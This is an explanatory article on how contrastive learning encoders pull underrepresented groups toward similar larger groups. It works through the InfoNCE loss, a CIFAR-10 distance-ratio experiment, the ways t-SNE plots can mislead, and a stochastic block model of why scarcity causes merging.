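# How Contrastive Learning Merges Underrepresented Groups with Similar Larger Groups, and the Harm This Does

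## How a contrastive encoder decides which examples lie close together

Contrastive learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, to turn images, sentences or other data into vectors, usually without labelled data. The vector for an example is called its representation. Training pulls the representations of similar examples together and pushes the rest apart. Developers then typically freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its representations, using a few labelled examples. If the encoder gives two kinds of example nearly the same representation, the classifier will struggle to tell them apart.

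This matters for groups with few examples in the training data, because the training method tends to pull their representations toward those of the most similar larger group. In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) kept only one automobile image in a hundred, and the representations of automobiles drifted toward those of trucks. When the groups are groups of people, this drift can harm them.

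### Vectors of length one

Most contrastive encoders scale every representation to length one, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions, often 128 or more. The dot product u·v of two representations u and v is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Because the vectors have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they are opposite.

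Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain why it helps to give all vectors the same length. Fixed lengths make training more stable. Without them, an encoder could sharpen its scores just by lengthening all its vectors. Fixed lengths also place the vectors on a sphere, where a simple linear classifier can separate any tight cluster from everything else with the one flat boundary it can draw.

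### The loss

Training needs positive pairs, meaning two examples, or two altered copies of one example, that ought to end up close. It also needs negatives, which are usually just other examples that happen to be at hand. The standard training objective, or loss, is InfoNCE, which comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Take one example as the anchor, with representation u. Let p be the representation of its positive partner and n₁ to nₘ those of the negatives. The loss for this anchor is

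ℓ = −log ( exp(u·p/τ) / ( exp(u·p/τ) + exp(u·n₁/τ) + … + exp(u·nₘ/τ) ) )

The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner from a set that also contains the negatives. Training adjusts the encoder to raise this probability, and so lower the loss, on average over all anchors. The temperature, τ, is a number the developer sets.

Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference separates two forces:

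ℓ = −u·p/τ + log ( exp(u·p/τ) + exp(u·n₁/τ) + … + exp(u·nₘ/τ) )

The first term attracts, because it falls as the anchor and its partner move together, and the second repels, because it falls as the negatives move away. The partner also appears in the second term, but this only weakens the attraction once the partner is easy to pick out. Wang and Isola proved that the split becomes exact as the number of negatives grows without limit. In that limit, the attracting term is lowest when both members of every positive pair get the same vector. The repelling term is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly, provided some encoder can achieve that. With a finite dataset, no encoder can do both perfectly, so training produces a compromise.

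A two-dimensional example shows how moving each point changes the loss. Let the anchor be u = (1, 0), its partner p = (0.8, 0.6) and a single negative n = (0.6, 0.8). The dot products are u·p = 0.8 and u·n = 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of picking the partner is exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(1.2)), or about 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. Moving the partner onto the anchor lowers the loss to 0.37. Moving the negative to (0, 1) instead, with the partner back at p, lowers it to 0.18.

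Temperature controls how much of the push falls on the nearest negatives. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) derived the gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each dot product. The pull on the partner always equals the total push on the negatives, and each negative's share of the push is proportional to exp(u·n/τ). Suppose the anchor above has two negatives, at (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The nearer one receives 77% of the push at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.8% at 0.1.

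At low temperatures, the loss mostly pushes away an anchor's closest neighbours, which are often examples of the same kind of thing. In Wang and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a temperature of 0.07 spread the images out more evenly, while 0.2 gave tighter local clusters with clearer gaps between them. They call this a dilemma because a useful encoder needs some even spread and some clustering.

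### Where the positive pairs come from

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method for images. In SimCLR, a positive pair is two copies of one photograph, altered by a random crop, a random colour distortion and some blur. The negatives are the altered copies of all the other photographs in the training batch, with no selection among them, so a batch of 8,192 photographs supplies 16,382 negatives for each pair. SimCLR computes the loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head. Developers discard this network after training and keep the representation from the layer before it.

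The choice of alterations strongly affects which features the encoder uses to match partners. Two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so with cropping alone an encoder can match them by colour and learn little about shapes. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* states that existing methods depend on the alterations to favour some features of the data over others.

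*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduces SimSiam, which also uses two altered copies of each image but has no negatives. Without negatives, an encoder could satisfy the attracting term perfectly by giving every image the same vector. SimSiam avoids this by treating the two copies differently. It passes one copy's representation through an additional small network, the predictor. Training then adjusts the encoder to bring the predictor's output closer to the other copy's representation, which it holds fixed for that step (the "stop-gradient"). On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear classifier on SimSiam's representations reached 67.7% accuracy. Without the stop-gradient it reached 0.1%, which is chance. Some researchers classify SimSiam separately because it doesn't contrast examples, but Maity and colleagues count it as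 contrastive learning and train encoders with both SimSiam and SimCLR.

Sentences are harder to alter than photographs, because removing a single word may change the meaning. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) instead passes the same unaltered sentence twice through a language model with dropout switched on. Dropout, a standard training technique, sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, here one in ten, so the two passes give slightly different vectors. These two vectors form the positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives. This method scored 82.5 on a benchmark of sentence similarity, compared with 75.9 for deleting one word. The score fell to 43.6 when both passes used the same dropout pattern, which made the two vectors identical.

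### Why members of a group end up together

None of these losses contains a term for groups. SimCLR treats two photographs of different automobiles as negatives, just as it does an automobile and a frog. Wang and Liu point out that swapping the positions of two images on the sphere, along with their altered copies, leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore be the same whether a dog lies beside another dog or beside a truck. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by placing each image exactly on top of its own altered copies while scattering the images themselves at random over the sphere. A classifier built on that encoder does barely better than guessing.

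Real encoders do not end up like that. After training, images of one class mostly sit together, and there are two explanations of why.

Zhang and colleagues explain this closeness by the overlap between altered copies of different images. Tightly cropped photographs of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre. Training pulls each photograph toward its own crop, and since the crops are nearly the same, the photographs move closer together. Two photographs that share no crop can also end up close if a chain of shared crops connects them, because the small distances along the chain add up to a distance that is still fairly small.

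This process can also link examples from different classes, since a tyre crop might just as well come from a truck. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), the conference paper that Zhang and colleagues later extended, measured this on real images by making the alterations stronger or weaker. With very strong alterations, 87.6% of the links ran between different classes and accuracy was 29%. With very weak alterations, the links stayed within classes but were too few to connect the examples in a class, and accuracy was 25%.

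Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, object that in practice altered copies of different images overlap too little to explain why contrastive learning works. Their explanation is that a network of limited complexity gives similar inputs similar outputs, even when the loss does not require it.

Saunshi and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data, strings of plus and minus ones in which only the first few entries determine the class and the alterations shrink the others. For these data there exist two encoders with the same loss, 4.939, but one allows perfect classification and the other only 50% accuracy, no better than chance. When they trained encoders on the data, a small neural network reached a loss of 5.039 and 74.1% accuracy. A linear encoder, which was too simple to reach the bad solutions, had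 a worse loss of 5.134 but 99.5% accuracy.

Later theory mostly supports them. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, proved that clusters can stay whole without any overlap if the network cannot split a cluster without also separating some image from its own altered copies. They also showed that no such guarantee is possible for an arbitrarily powerful network. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, proved that when the alterations leave some underlying features of the data unchanged, the loss can favour a distorted layout over a faithful one. Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit the prediction that the design of the network then matters more. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) sets out to explain why encoders trained only on images of noise produce features that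 work remarkably well on real photographs. Those training images contain no real objects, so shared crops of objects cannot fully explain why contrastive learning works.

The two explanations are compatible, and both probably apply to any real encoder. In either case, the encoder relies on resemblance between inputs instead of labels. Without anyone deciding that two groups belong together, it can treat them as similar because their altered copies look alike or because the network responds to them similarly.

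### Measuring the distance between two groups

To measure whether one group has moved toward another, Maity and colleagues use the average cosine distance between them. They pair each member of group A with each member of group B, compute one minus the cosine of the angle between the two representations, and average over all the pairs. The distance ranges from 0, when all the vectors coincide, to 2, when the two groups sit at opposite points of the sphere.

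A short calculation shows what this number depends on. Let A have representations a₁ to aᵣ and B have b₁ to bₛ, all of length one, so that each cosine is a dot product. The distance is then

D(A, B) = 1 − (1/rs) × (the sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all pairs)

The dot product distributes over addition just as ordinary multiplication does. The sum over all pairs therefore equals (a₁ + … + aᵣ)·(b₁ + … + bₛ). Dividing the first bracket by r and the second by s turns them into the groups' mean vectors, ā and b̄, which gives

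D(A, B) = 1 − ā·b̄ = 1 − |ā| |b̄| cos θ

where |ā| and |b̄| are the lengths of the mean vectors and θ is the angle between them.

The average cosine distance between two groups depends on how tightly each group is packed as well as on the angle between their mean vectors. Each member's vector has length one, but the group's mean vector has length one only if all the members point the same way, and it gets shorter as the group spreads out. Suppose the mean vectors of two groups are 60 degrees apart, so that cos θ is 0.5. If both groups are perfectly tight, the distance is 0.50. If both spread out until their mean vectors have length 0.8, the distance rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.68, although the angle hasn't changed. When the mean vectors are more than 90 degrees apart, spreading out lowers the distance instead.

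If a group is spread so evenly that its mean vector is zero, its average cosine distance to every other group is exactly 1, wherever those groups lie. Wang and Isola ran into the same property when they looked for a measure of how evenly representations cover the sphere. They could not use the average dot product because it is the same for every arrangement with a mean of zero. A fall in average cosine distance can therefore result either from two groups turning toward each other or from one of them becoming more compact.

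### Where contrastive encoders are in use

Contrastive learning is now common. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes InfoNCE as a widely used objective. Zaliaduonis and colleagues rank contrastive learning among the most widely adopted ways of learning from unlabelled data, and list applications in language, images, video, biology, physics and climate science. *PvP* (2025) uses contrastive representations to train humanoid robots.

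The two items in a positive pair can be different things. Models that handle images and text together usually pair a picture with its caption. CLIP, an image-text model from 2021, was trained with a variant of the contrastive loss, and Maity and colleagues note that image generators such as DALL·E 2 were built on CLIP. For text search, developers have long trained encoders on questions paired with passages that answer them, often using one encoder for the questions and another for the passages. The search system then ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's vector, so the distances learned in training directly determine which passages the user sees.

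## What it means for a scarce group to merge with a similar one

A scarce group merges with a larger one when an encoder places the two closer together than it would have if both had been plentiful. The comparison is between two encoders trained with the same settings, one on data in which the group is scarce and the other on balanced data. Any good encoder will place automobiles and trucks fairly close together because they look alike, so closeness alone is not a sign of merging.

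Each training run may rotate all the vectors on the sphere differently, so two encoders can give the same photograph of an automobile unrelated vectors. Rotation doesn't change the angles between vectors, though, so the average cosine distance between two groups is comparable across encoders.

Two groups have merged completely when their representations are so mixed that no classifier could separate them, and partially when their representations have only moved closer together. Research papers tend to call both "collapse", a word they also use for several other things.

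### Other things called collapse

Merging can bring automobiles and trucks together while both stay as far from horses as before. Complete collapse, as *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) uses the term, destroys the differences between all groups, because the encoder gives every input the same vector. SimSiam does this without its stop-gradient. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, studied how collapse can begin. In their simplified model, nothing collapses as long as every example fits consistently into a class, but a small fraction of examples that don't fit is enough to cause a slow collapse after performance has already improved. Adding a stop-gradient to the model keeps the classes apart.

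In dimensional collapse, representations use fewer directions than they have coordinates. For example, an encoder may produce vectors with 128 coordinates that all lie in a much smaller subspace. Researchers test for collapse by measuring how much the representations vary along perpendicular directions. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) counts a direction as collapsed when the variance along it falls below a small threshold. Researchers disagree about the causes. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse* attributes it to alterations that vary some features too strongly and to training's own tendency to settle on solutions with few dimensions. A later explanation attributed the collapse to the weights in the network's earlier layers, but *On the Role of the Projector* shows that a mismatch between successive layers can cause it even when the earlier layers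 use all their dimensions. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the collapse affects the output of the discarded projection head and not the representations before it.

Dimensional collapse and merging can occur separately. If all the representations lay on a single circle, automobiles could still be on one side and trucks on the other. An encoder that uses all 128 dimensions could mix the representations of the two groups.

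In neural collapse, each class shrinks to a single point. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, say it is common late in training with labels. As the members of each class gather at their mean, the class means spread out until every pair is the same distance apart. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means is then −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the effect as often beneficial and distinguishes it from "model collapse", the decline of generative models that train on their own output. But neural collapse can also have a drawback. *The Details Matter* (2022) examines contrastive learning with labels, in which examples of the same class form positive pairs. The loss is lowest when all cats get the same vector, but the encoder then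 discards every difference among cats that the label leaves out.

Neural collapse shrinks the spread within each group, so it differs from merging, which brings groups closer together. In its usual form, neural collapse leaves the classes as far apart as possible. The two can still occur together, as they do in the simplified graph model that Maity and colleagues use to explain merging. In real encoders trained without labels, however, Luthra and colleagues found that the variation within a class stays large overall and shrinks mainly along the directions that separate one class from another.

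Scarce classes can also merge with one another. In minority collapse, several of them end up at one shared vector, and *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that this can happen in contrastive learning too. This differs from the case of scarce automobiles, which drift toward a class that is still plentiful.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

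To measure merging, Maity and colleagues made one class of CIFAR-10 scarce at a time. The dataset has ten classes, each with 5,000 training photographs. They kept a random 50 photographs (1%) from one class, left the other nine classes whole, and used SimCLR to train an encoder, a standard 34-layer image network called ResNet-34. For comparison, they trained the same network with the same settings on the full, balanced dataset. They used the class labels only to remove photographs and measure the results, not to train the encoders. They report each result over ten repetitions.

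Their measure is a ratio of two average cosine distances. If A is the class they made scarce and B is any other class, then

RH(A, B) = D(A, B) after training with A scarce ÷ D(A, B) after balanced training

A ratio of 1 means that scarcity didn't change the distance between the two classes, and a ratio below 1 means that they ended up closer. The paper's name for this ratio, RH, stands for "representation harm". "Distance ratio" is more neutral and better suited to classes such as automobiles, which can't be harmed.

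*An Investigation of Representation & Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, by Maity, Agarwal and colleagues, discusses the most similar pairs of classes. Its conference slides give the ratios for all pairs among six of the ten classes. Each row of the table is a separate experiment in which the class named on the left was scarce.

| Scarce class | Airplane | Ship | Automobile | Truck | Deer | Horse |
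|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.077 | 0.940 | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Ship | 0.887 | 1.154 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Automobile | 0.935 | 0.914 | 1.041 | 0.780 | 1.012 | 1.008 |
| Truck | 0.950 | 0.916 | 0.832 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.982 |
| Deer | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.006 | 1.126 | 0.953 |
| Horse | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.010 | 0.993 | 0.852 | 1.068 |

In every row, the lowest ratio belongs to the class that most people would pick as the closest match. Scarce automobiles moved toward trucks (0.78) and scarce trucks toward automobiles (0.832). Horses and deer also moved toward each other when either was scarce, as did ships and airplanes. The margins of error are small, at ±0.009 for automobiles and trucks and at most ±0.016 in the table, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the pattern.

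Maity and colleagues call these pairs semantically similar, but they base this partly on the backgrounds of the images. Automobiles and trucks are both road vehicles. Ships and airplanes tend to appear against blue water or sky, and deer and horses are mammals that tend to appear against green. An encoder that relies on resemblance between inputs can use the background as well as the object. Maity and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, so the experiment shows that scarce classes move toward classes that look similar to people, but not which visual features are responsible.

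The effect also depends on which class in a pair is scarce. The distance between horses and deer fell by about 15% when horses were scarce, but only 5% when deer were scarce. The distance between ships and airplanes fell by 11% when ships were scarce and 6% when airplanes were. Maity and colleagues don't explain the difference. Similarity between two classes is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why the results differ.

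Automobiles moved toward ships (a ratio of 0.914) and airplanes (0.935) as well as trucks. All twelve ratios between two vehicle classes are below 1, while the ratios between a vehicle and an animal are much closer to 1, from 0.973 to 1.012. A scarce class therefore seems to move toward all the classes similar to it, and most toward the nearest one. This pattern also rules out complete collapse, which would have shrunk the distances to deer and horses too.

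The paper also reports results from repeating the experiment with SimSiam, using three repetitions. The ratios for automobiles and trucks were 0.834 and 0.882. The paper gives a single figure for each of the other pairs, 0.878 for airplanes and ships and 0.827 for deer and horses. Deer and horses therefore merged at least as much as automobiles and trucks with SimSiam, so which pair merges most may depend on the training method. The replication also shows that merging doesn't require negatives, because SimSiam doesn't use them.

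In a further experiment, they cut each class to 5% of its photographs (250) instead of 1%. They present the results as heat maps in an appendix and draw no conclusions from them. All the distance ratios they discuss for CIFAR-10 therefore come from a hundredfold cut. This is a severe reduction, and a group with a tenth or a third of its balanced share may well merge far less.

### How much merging a ratio of 0.78 represents

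A ratio of 0.78 means that the average distance between automobiles and trucks fell by 22%. Although this effect is called collapse, the two groups merged only partially. Even when automobiles were scarce, a classifier trained on balanced labels could still tell most automobiles from trucks.

The percentage can understate the change, however, because even completely merged groups have an average distance above zero, due to the spread within each group. As an invented example, suppose the mean vectors of automobiles and trucks both have length 0.7 and start 60 degrees apart. By the formula for average cosine distance, the groups start at 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.755. If the mean vectors then turn until they coincide, the distance is still 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Complete merging would then give a ratio of 0.68, and a ratio of 0.78 would be about two thirds of the way there. Maity and colleagues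 publish the ratios without the underlying distances, so readers can't do the same calculation for the real encoders.

The table's diagonal compares each scarce class with itself, which helps to show whether the class turned toward its neighbour or only became more compact. The ratios run from 1.00 to 1.15, so none of the six classes became tighter when scarce, and most spread out somewhat. The merging in these encoders is therefore different from neural collapse, and tighter packing of the automobiles can't explain why they ended up closer to trucks.

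The extra spread cannot explain it either. The automobiles' distance to one another rose by 4%, which would shorten a mean vector of length 0.7 to about 0.68. This change has little effect on the distance to trucks, and it increases that distance if the two means are less than 90 degrees apart. The trucks could have become more compact, since the table does not give their spread when automobiles are scarce, but it is more likely that the two classes turned toward each other.

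The spread of a scarce class affects how the weaker results should be read. Scarce airplanes moved closer to every other class in the table, including deer (0.973) and horses (0.975). A simpler explanation than collapse is that they spread out by about 8%, which alone would lower their average distance to any class whose mean vector is more than 90 degrees from theirs. Maity and colleagues treat any ratio below 1 as a sign of collapse, which would mean that airplanes collapsed into horses. It is safer to compare a ratio with the others in its row than with 1. In the airplane row, the ratio of 0.94 for ships then looks like weak evidence of merging, whereas 0.78 for automobiles and trucks is clearly lower than the rest.

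An average also doesn't show whether every automobile moved a little toward the trucks or a minority moved all the way while the rest stayed put. The slight rise in spread among automobiles is consistent with the second possibility, but also with others. The difference matters because in the second case a classifier would fail on particular kinds of automobile and do well on the rest.

The average cosine distance also counts variation in every direction, although only some directions matter for telling two classes apart. To avoid this, Luthra and colleagues propose taking the variance of one class along the line through the two class means and dividing it by the squared distance between the means. Variation at right angles to the line doesn't count because it doesn't move an example closer to the other class. In their experiments, this quantity fell sharply during training even when the total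 variation stayed large, and it closely tracked the errors of classifiers trained on a few labelled examples. The distance ratio can't show whether two classes that moved 22% closer also varied less along this line, which could leave them just as easy to separate.

### Why a two-dimensional picture can mislead

Maity and colleagues introduce their finding with two pictures made with t-SNE, a popular method for drawing vectors with many coordinates as dots on a page. Automobiles and trucks form separate clusters when the encoder is trained on balanced data, but cluster together when automobiles are scarce. The merging looks more dramatic in the pictures than expected from a 22% fall in distance, which can happen because of how t-SNE works.

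t-SNE first gives each pair of points an affinity, which is high for close neighbours. The affinity of point j to point i is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them. The method scales these values so that they add up to 1 for each point i, and chooses σ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges dots on the page so that affinities computed from the dots match the original ones as well as possible.

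Because of the scaling, the picture depends much more on which points are neighbours than on the distances between them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the picture unchanged, because this multiplies all of a point's affinities by the same factor, which the scaling cancels. Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the picture either. They also used a real dataset of 2,638 cells to build an artificial one that has much weaker clusters but gives essentially the same picture.

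This matters for the distance ratio because the squared distance between vectors of length one is twice their cosine distance. Suppose automobiles have a cosine of 0.8 with one another and 0.4 with trucks. Halving the cosine between every two images, which is possible if the space has enough dimensions, raises the cosine distance from automobiles to trucks from 0.6 to 0.8, a ratio of 1.33. The t-SNE picture stays the same, because halving the cosines halves all the squared distances and adds 1 to each, and neither step affects the result. A t-SNE picture can therefore fail to show a large change in distance.

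t-SNE can also exaggerate a small difference. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by 1% or less, and got very different pictures. They proved that, for suitably chosen data, changes this small can turn any picture t-SNE can produce into any other. Real representations are rarely this sensitive to small changes, but vectors with many coordinates often do lie at nearly equal distances from one another.

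A t-SNE plot can also misplace small groups. Every point's affinities add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is very far away, so t-SNE has to draw each point near something. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud. The fraudulent users differed clearly from the rest, but t-SNE scattered them among the ordinary users. Principal component analysis, an older method that projects the data onto the directions in which it varies most, kept the two groups mostly apart. A t-SNE plot could therefore show the few members of a scarce group inside a larger group even when the encoder has placed them well outside it.

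t-SNE does have a guarantee in its favour. Earlier work proved that when the original data contain tight, well-separated clusters, the picture will show them. If the automobiles were still such a cluster after training with few examples, t-SNE should have drawn them as one. The picture is thus some evidence that the boundary between automobiles and trucks had weakened, but it can't show by how much.

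## Why the training objective pulls a scarce group toward its most similar neighbour

When automobiles are scarce, SimCLR moves them toward trucks rather than deer, although its loss has no term for any of these classes. Maity and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that consists of a set of examples, a record of which ones count as similar, and a vector for each example that can take any position on the sphere. The model has no photographs or neural network, so if a scarce group merges with a similar one there, the loss alone is enough to cause merging.

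### A random graph of similar examples

In this model, each example is a node in a graph, and two examples are linked if training uses them as a positive pair. Each example belongs to one of K groups. Links are random, and the probability that two examples are linked depends only on their groups. This kind of graph is called a stochastic block model and was first used in the 1980s to model social networks.

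Two sets of numbers describe the graph. The share πₖ is the probability that an example belongs to group k, so a scarce group has a small share. The connectivity αₖⱼ is the probability that a member of group k is linked to a member of group j. A group's connectivity with itself, αₖₖ, is usually its highest. Automobiles would have high connectivity with other automobiles, lower connectivity with trucks and almost none with frogs.

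The loss is a version of InfoNCE in which an example can have many partners. For example i, with representation vᵢ, it is

ℓᵢ = −(average of vᵢ·vⱼ/τ over all j linked to i) + log(average of exp(vᵢ·vₗ/τ) over all examples l)

The first term pulls an example toward its partners, and the second pushes it away from the whole dataset. Training minimises the average of ℓᵢ over all examples. Node2vec, which turns the nodes of a network into vectors, uses the same loss, so the results also apply to networks of people or web pages.

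A real encoder computes each vector from an image, and its design limits which arrangements of vectors it can produce. Maity and colleagues remove this limit by letting every vector move freely, to separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the network and the training procedure.

### From single examples to whole groups

Their main result, Theorem 3.2, describes the arrangement with the lowest loss in a very large graph. It assumes that every group has some links and that each group's mean vector settles down as the graph grows. According to the theorem, all members of a group then share one vector, a form of neural collapse. Call the vector for group k hₖ. The group vectors are the vectors of length one that minimise

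−Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ wₖⱼ hₖ·hⱼ/τ + Σₖ πₖ log Σⱼ πⱼ exp(hₖ·hⱼ/τ)

where Σₖ means adding up over all groups k, and

wₖⱼ = πⱼαₖⱼ / Σₘ πₘαₖₘ

The attraction weight wₖⱼ is the fraction of group k's links that lead to group j. It determines how much of the pull on group k comes from group j. The weights for each group add up to 1.

The proof replaces individual examples with group averages. In a large graph, an example in group k links to each group j in nearly the proportion wₖⱼ, so the attracting term depends only on the groups' mean vectors.

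The repelling term contains averages of exponentials. Because the exponential curve bends upward, varied values have a higher average exponential than equal values with the same mean. For example, the values 1 and −1 have a mean of 0, but their exponentials average 1.54, while exp(0) is 1. Variation within a group therefore raises the repelling term above the value it would have if every member were at the group's mean. Variation doesn't improve the attracting term, so the loss is lowest when the members of each group coincide. This step of the proof reduces the problem to placing K vectors, one for each group.

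### How a scarce group's links divide

In an example with invented numbers, three groups each have an internal connectivity of 0.9. Groups 1 and 2, which could be automobiles and trucks, have a connectivity of 0.4 with each other. Group 3, which could be frogs, has no links to either.

Suppose 6,400 examples are split equally among three groups, so each group has about 2,133 members. A member of group 1 has about 1,920 links within its own group and 853 to group 2, so 31% of its attraction is toward group 2.

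Suppose group 1 shrinks to 100 members, a 1/64 share, while the other two groups have 3,150 each. A member of group 1 then has only 90 links within its own group but 1,260 to group 2. Its attraction weight toward group 2 rises to 93%, although the connectivity between the two groups is still 0.4. A member of group 2 has 2,835 links within its own group and 40 to group 1, so only 1.4% of its attraction is toward group 1.

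The same calculation with a weaker connection between the groups gives a similar shift:

| Connectivity between groups 1 and 2 | Share of group 1 | Group 1's attraction toward group 2 | Group 2's attraction toward group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 1/64 | 93% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1/64 | 78% | 0.4% |

Attraction weights depend on the relative number of links to each group, so a large group can attract a member of a scarce group more strongly than the scarce group's own members do, even if a link is much less likely for each pair across the two groups. After the cut, the CIFAR-10 experiment had 50 automobiles and 5,000 trucks. If an automobile were 100 times as likely to have a link to another automobile as to a truck, the two classes would still attract it equally.

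The weights may also explain why merging in that experiment depended on which class of a pair was scarce. The connectivity between two groups is the same in both directions, but one group can have higher connectivity with itself than the other does. For instance, if photographs of one class are more varied than those of the other, its members have fewer links to each other to keep them from merging when that class is scarce. Nobody has measured these connectivities, so this is only a possible explanation.

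### Why repulsion doesn't cancel the attraction

The attraction weights alone don't prove that the groups merge, because a large group also repels more strongly. Each group's repulsion has weights too:

pₖⱼ = πⱼ exp(hₖ·hⱼ/τ) / Σₘ πₘ exp(hₖ·hₘ/τ)

If the dot product h₁·h₂ rises slightly, the objective changes at a rate proportional to

π₁(p₁₂ − w₁₂) + π₂(p₂₁ − w₂₁)

While this quantity is negative, attraction outweighs repulsion, so groups 1 and 2 move together. The attraction and repulsion weights toward group 2 both rise as group 2's share grows.

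If groups 1 and 2 were the only groups, the two changes would cancel exactly. Write α for the connectivity between the groups and β for the connectivity within each. Attraction and repulsion then balance when

h₁·h₂ = 1 + τ log(α/β)

as long as this is at least −1. The shares don't appear in the formula. With connectivities of 0.4 and 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the cosine is 0.19 whether group 1 makes up half the data or a thousandth. So with only two groups, scarcity doesn't cause merging in this model at all.

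Merging requires a third group that is less similar to the scarce one. In this example, group 1 is the group that becomes scarce. It has a cosine of 0.19 with group 2, and group 3 lies opposite group 2. When all three groups have equal shares of the data, group 2 accounts for 31% of the attraction on group 1 and 25% of the repulsion, so its attraction and repulsion nearly balance. When group 1's share falls to 1/64, group 2 accounts for 93% of the attraction but only 57% of the repulsion. Group 3 accounts for another 39% of the repulsion and exerts no attraction to offset it. Group 1 therefore moves toward group 2 and away from group 3.

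This makes sense because the loss measures how well an example's partners stand out from the rest of the data. When a third of the data are automobiles, an encoder has to separate automobiles from trucks to make an automobile's partners stand out. When automobiles are very rare, most of an automobile's partners are trucks, and nearly all the rest of the data are trucks or frogs. Separating automobiles from trucks then does little to lower the loss, while separating automobiles from frogs still helps.

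The table shows the cosine between groups 1 and 2 that minimises the objective at a temperature of 1. The values come from solving the theorem's formula, not from measuring trained encoders.

| Connectivity between groups 1 and 2 | Equal shares | Group 1 has a share of 1/64 | Group 1's share approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

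The bottom row shows the effect of scarcity without similarity. Three unconnected groups with equal shares spread out evenly, with a cosine of −0.5 between any two. When group 1 becomes scarce, the two large groups move to opposite sides of the sphere, leaving group 1 halfway between them. Its distance to each falls by about 30% (a distance ratio of 0.70), although it has no links to either. So even in this model, a distance ratio has to be compared with the ratios for other groups as well as with 1.

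*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* supports this point with a related theorem. Its model also lets vectors move freely, but positive pairs always come from the same class, so no links run between classes. In the best arrangement, if two classes have equal shares, every other class has the same cosine with both. A scarce class of automobiles would end up equally far from trucks and deer, which both kept all their photographs in the CIFAR-10 experiment. In the real encoders, the distance ratio was 0.78 for trucks and 1.012 for deer, a difference that scarcity without connectivity can't explain.

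The same paper treats the dot products between the vectors as the unknowns, because its objective is hard to minimise over the vectors themselves. In the dot products, the objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, which means it has no false minima where a search could get stuck. The objective of Maity and colleagues is also convex in the dot products, so the cosines in the table are the best possible for these connectivities, not just better than nearby arrangements.

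### The simulation

Maity and colleagues also tested the model on small random graphs with three groups, where only groups 1 and 2 had links to each other. They started with 64 nodes in group 1, then cut it to 16 and to 4. For each graph, they minimised the loss directly with 30,000 steps of gradient descent, updating each node's vector separately. Although they didn't force members of a group to share a vector, the cosines between members' vectors ended up very close to 1.

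| Nodes in group 1 | Cosine between groups 1 and 2 | Cosine between groups 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.52 ± 0.08 | −0.87 ± 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | −1.00 |

As group 1 shrank, it moved closer to group 2, and groups 2 and 3 moved to opposite sides of the sphere. Both changes match the explanation above. When group 1 has 64 nodes, it lies about 60 degrees from group 2 on the same side of the sphere, so neither can be exactly opposite group 3. When group 1 has only four nodes, it has little influence on the other groups, so group 2 can move to the point opposite group 3.

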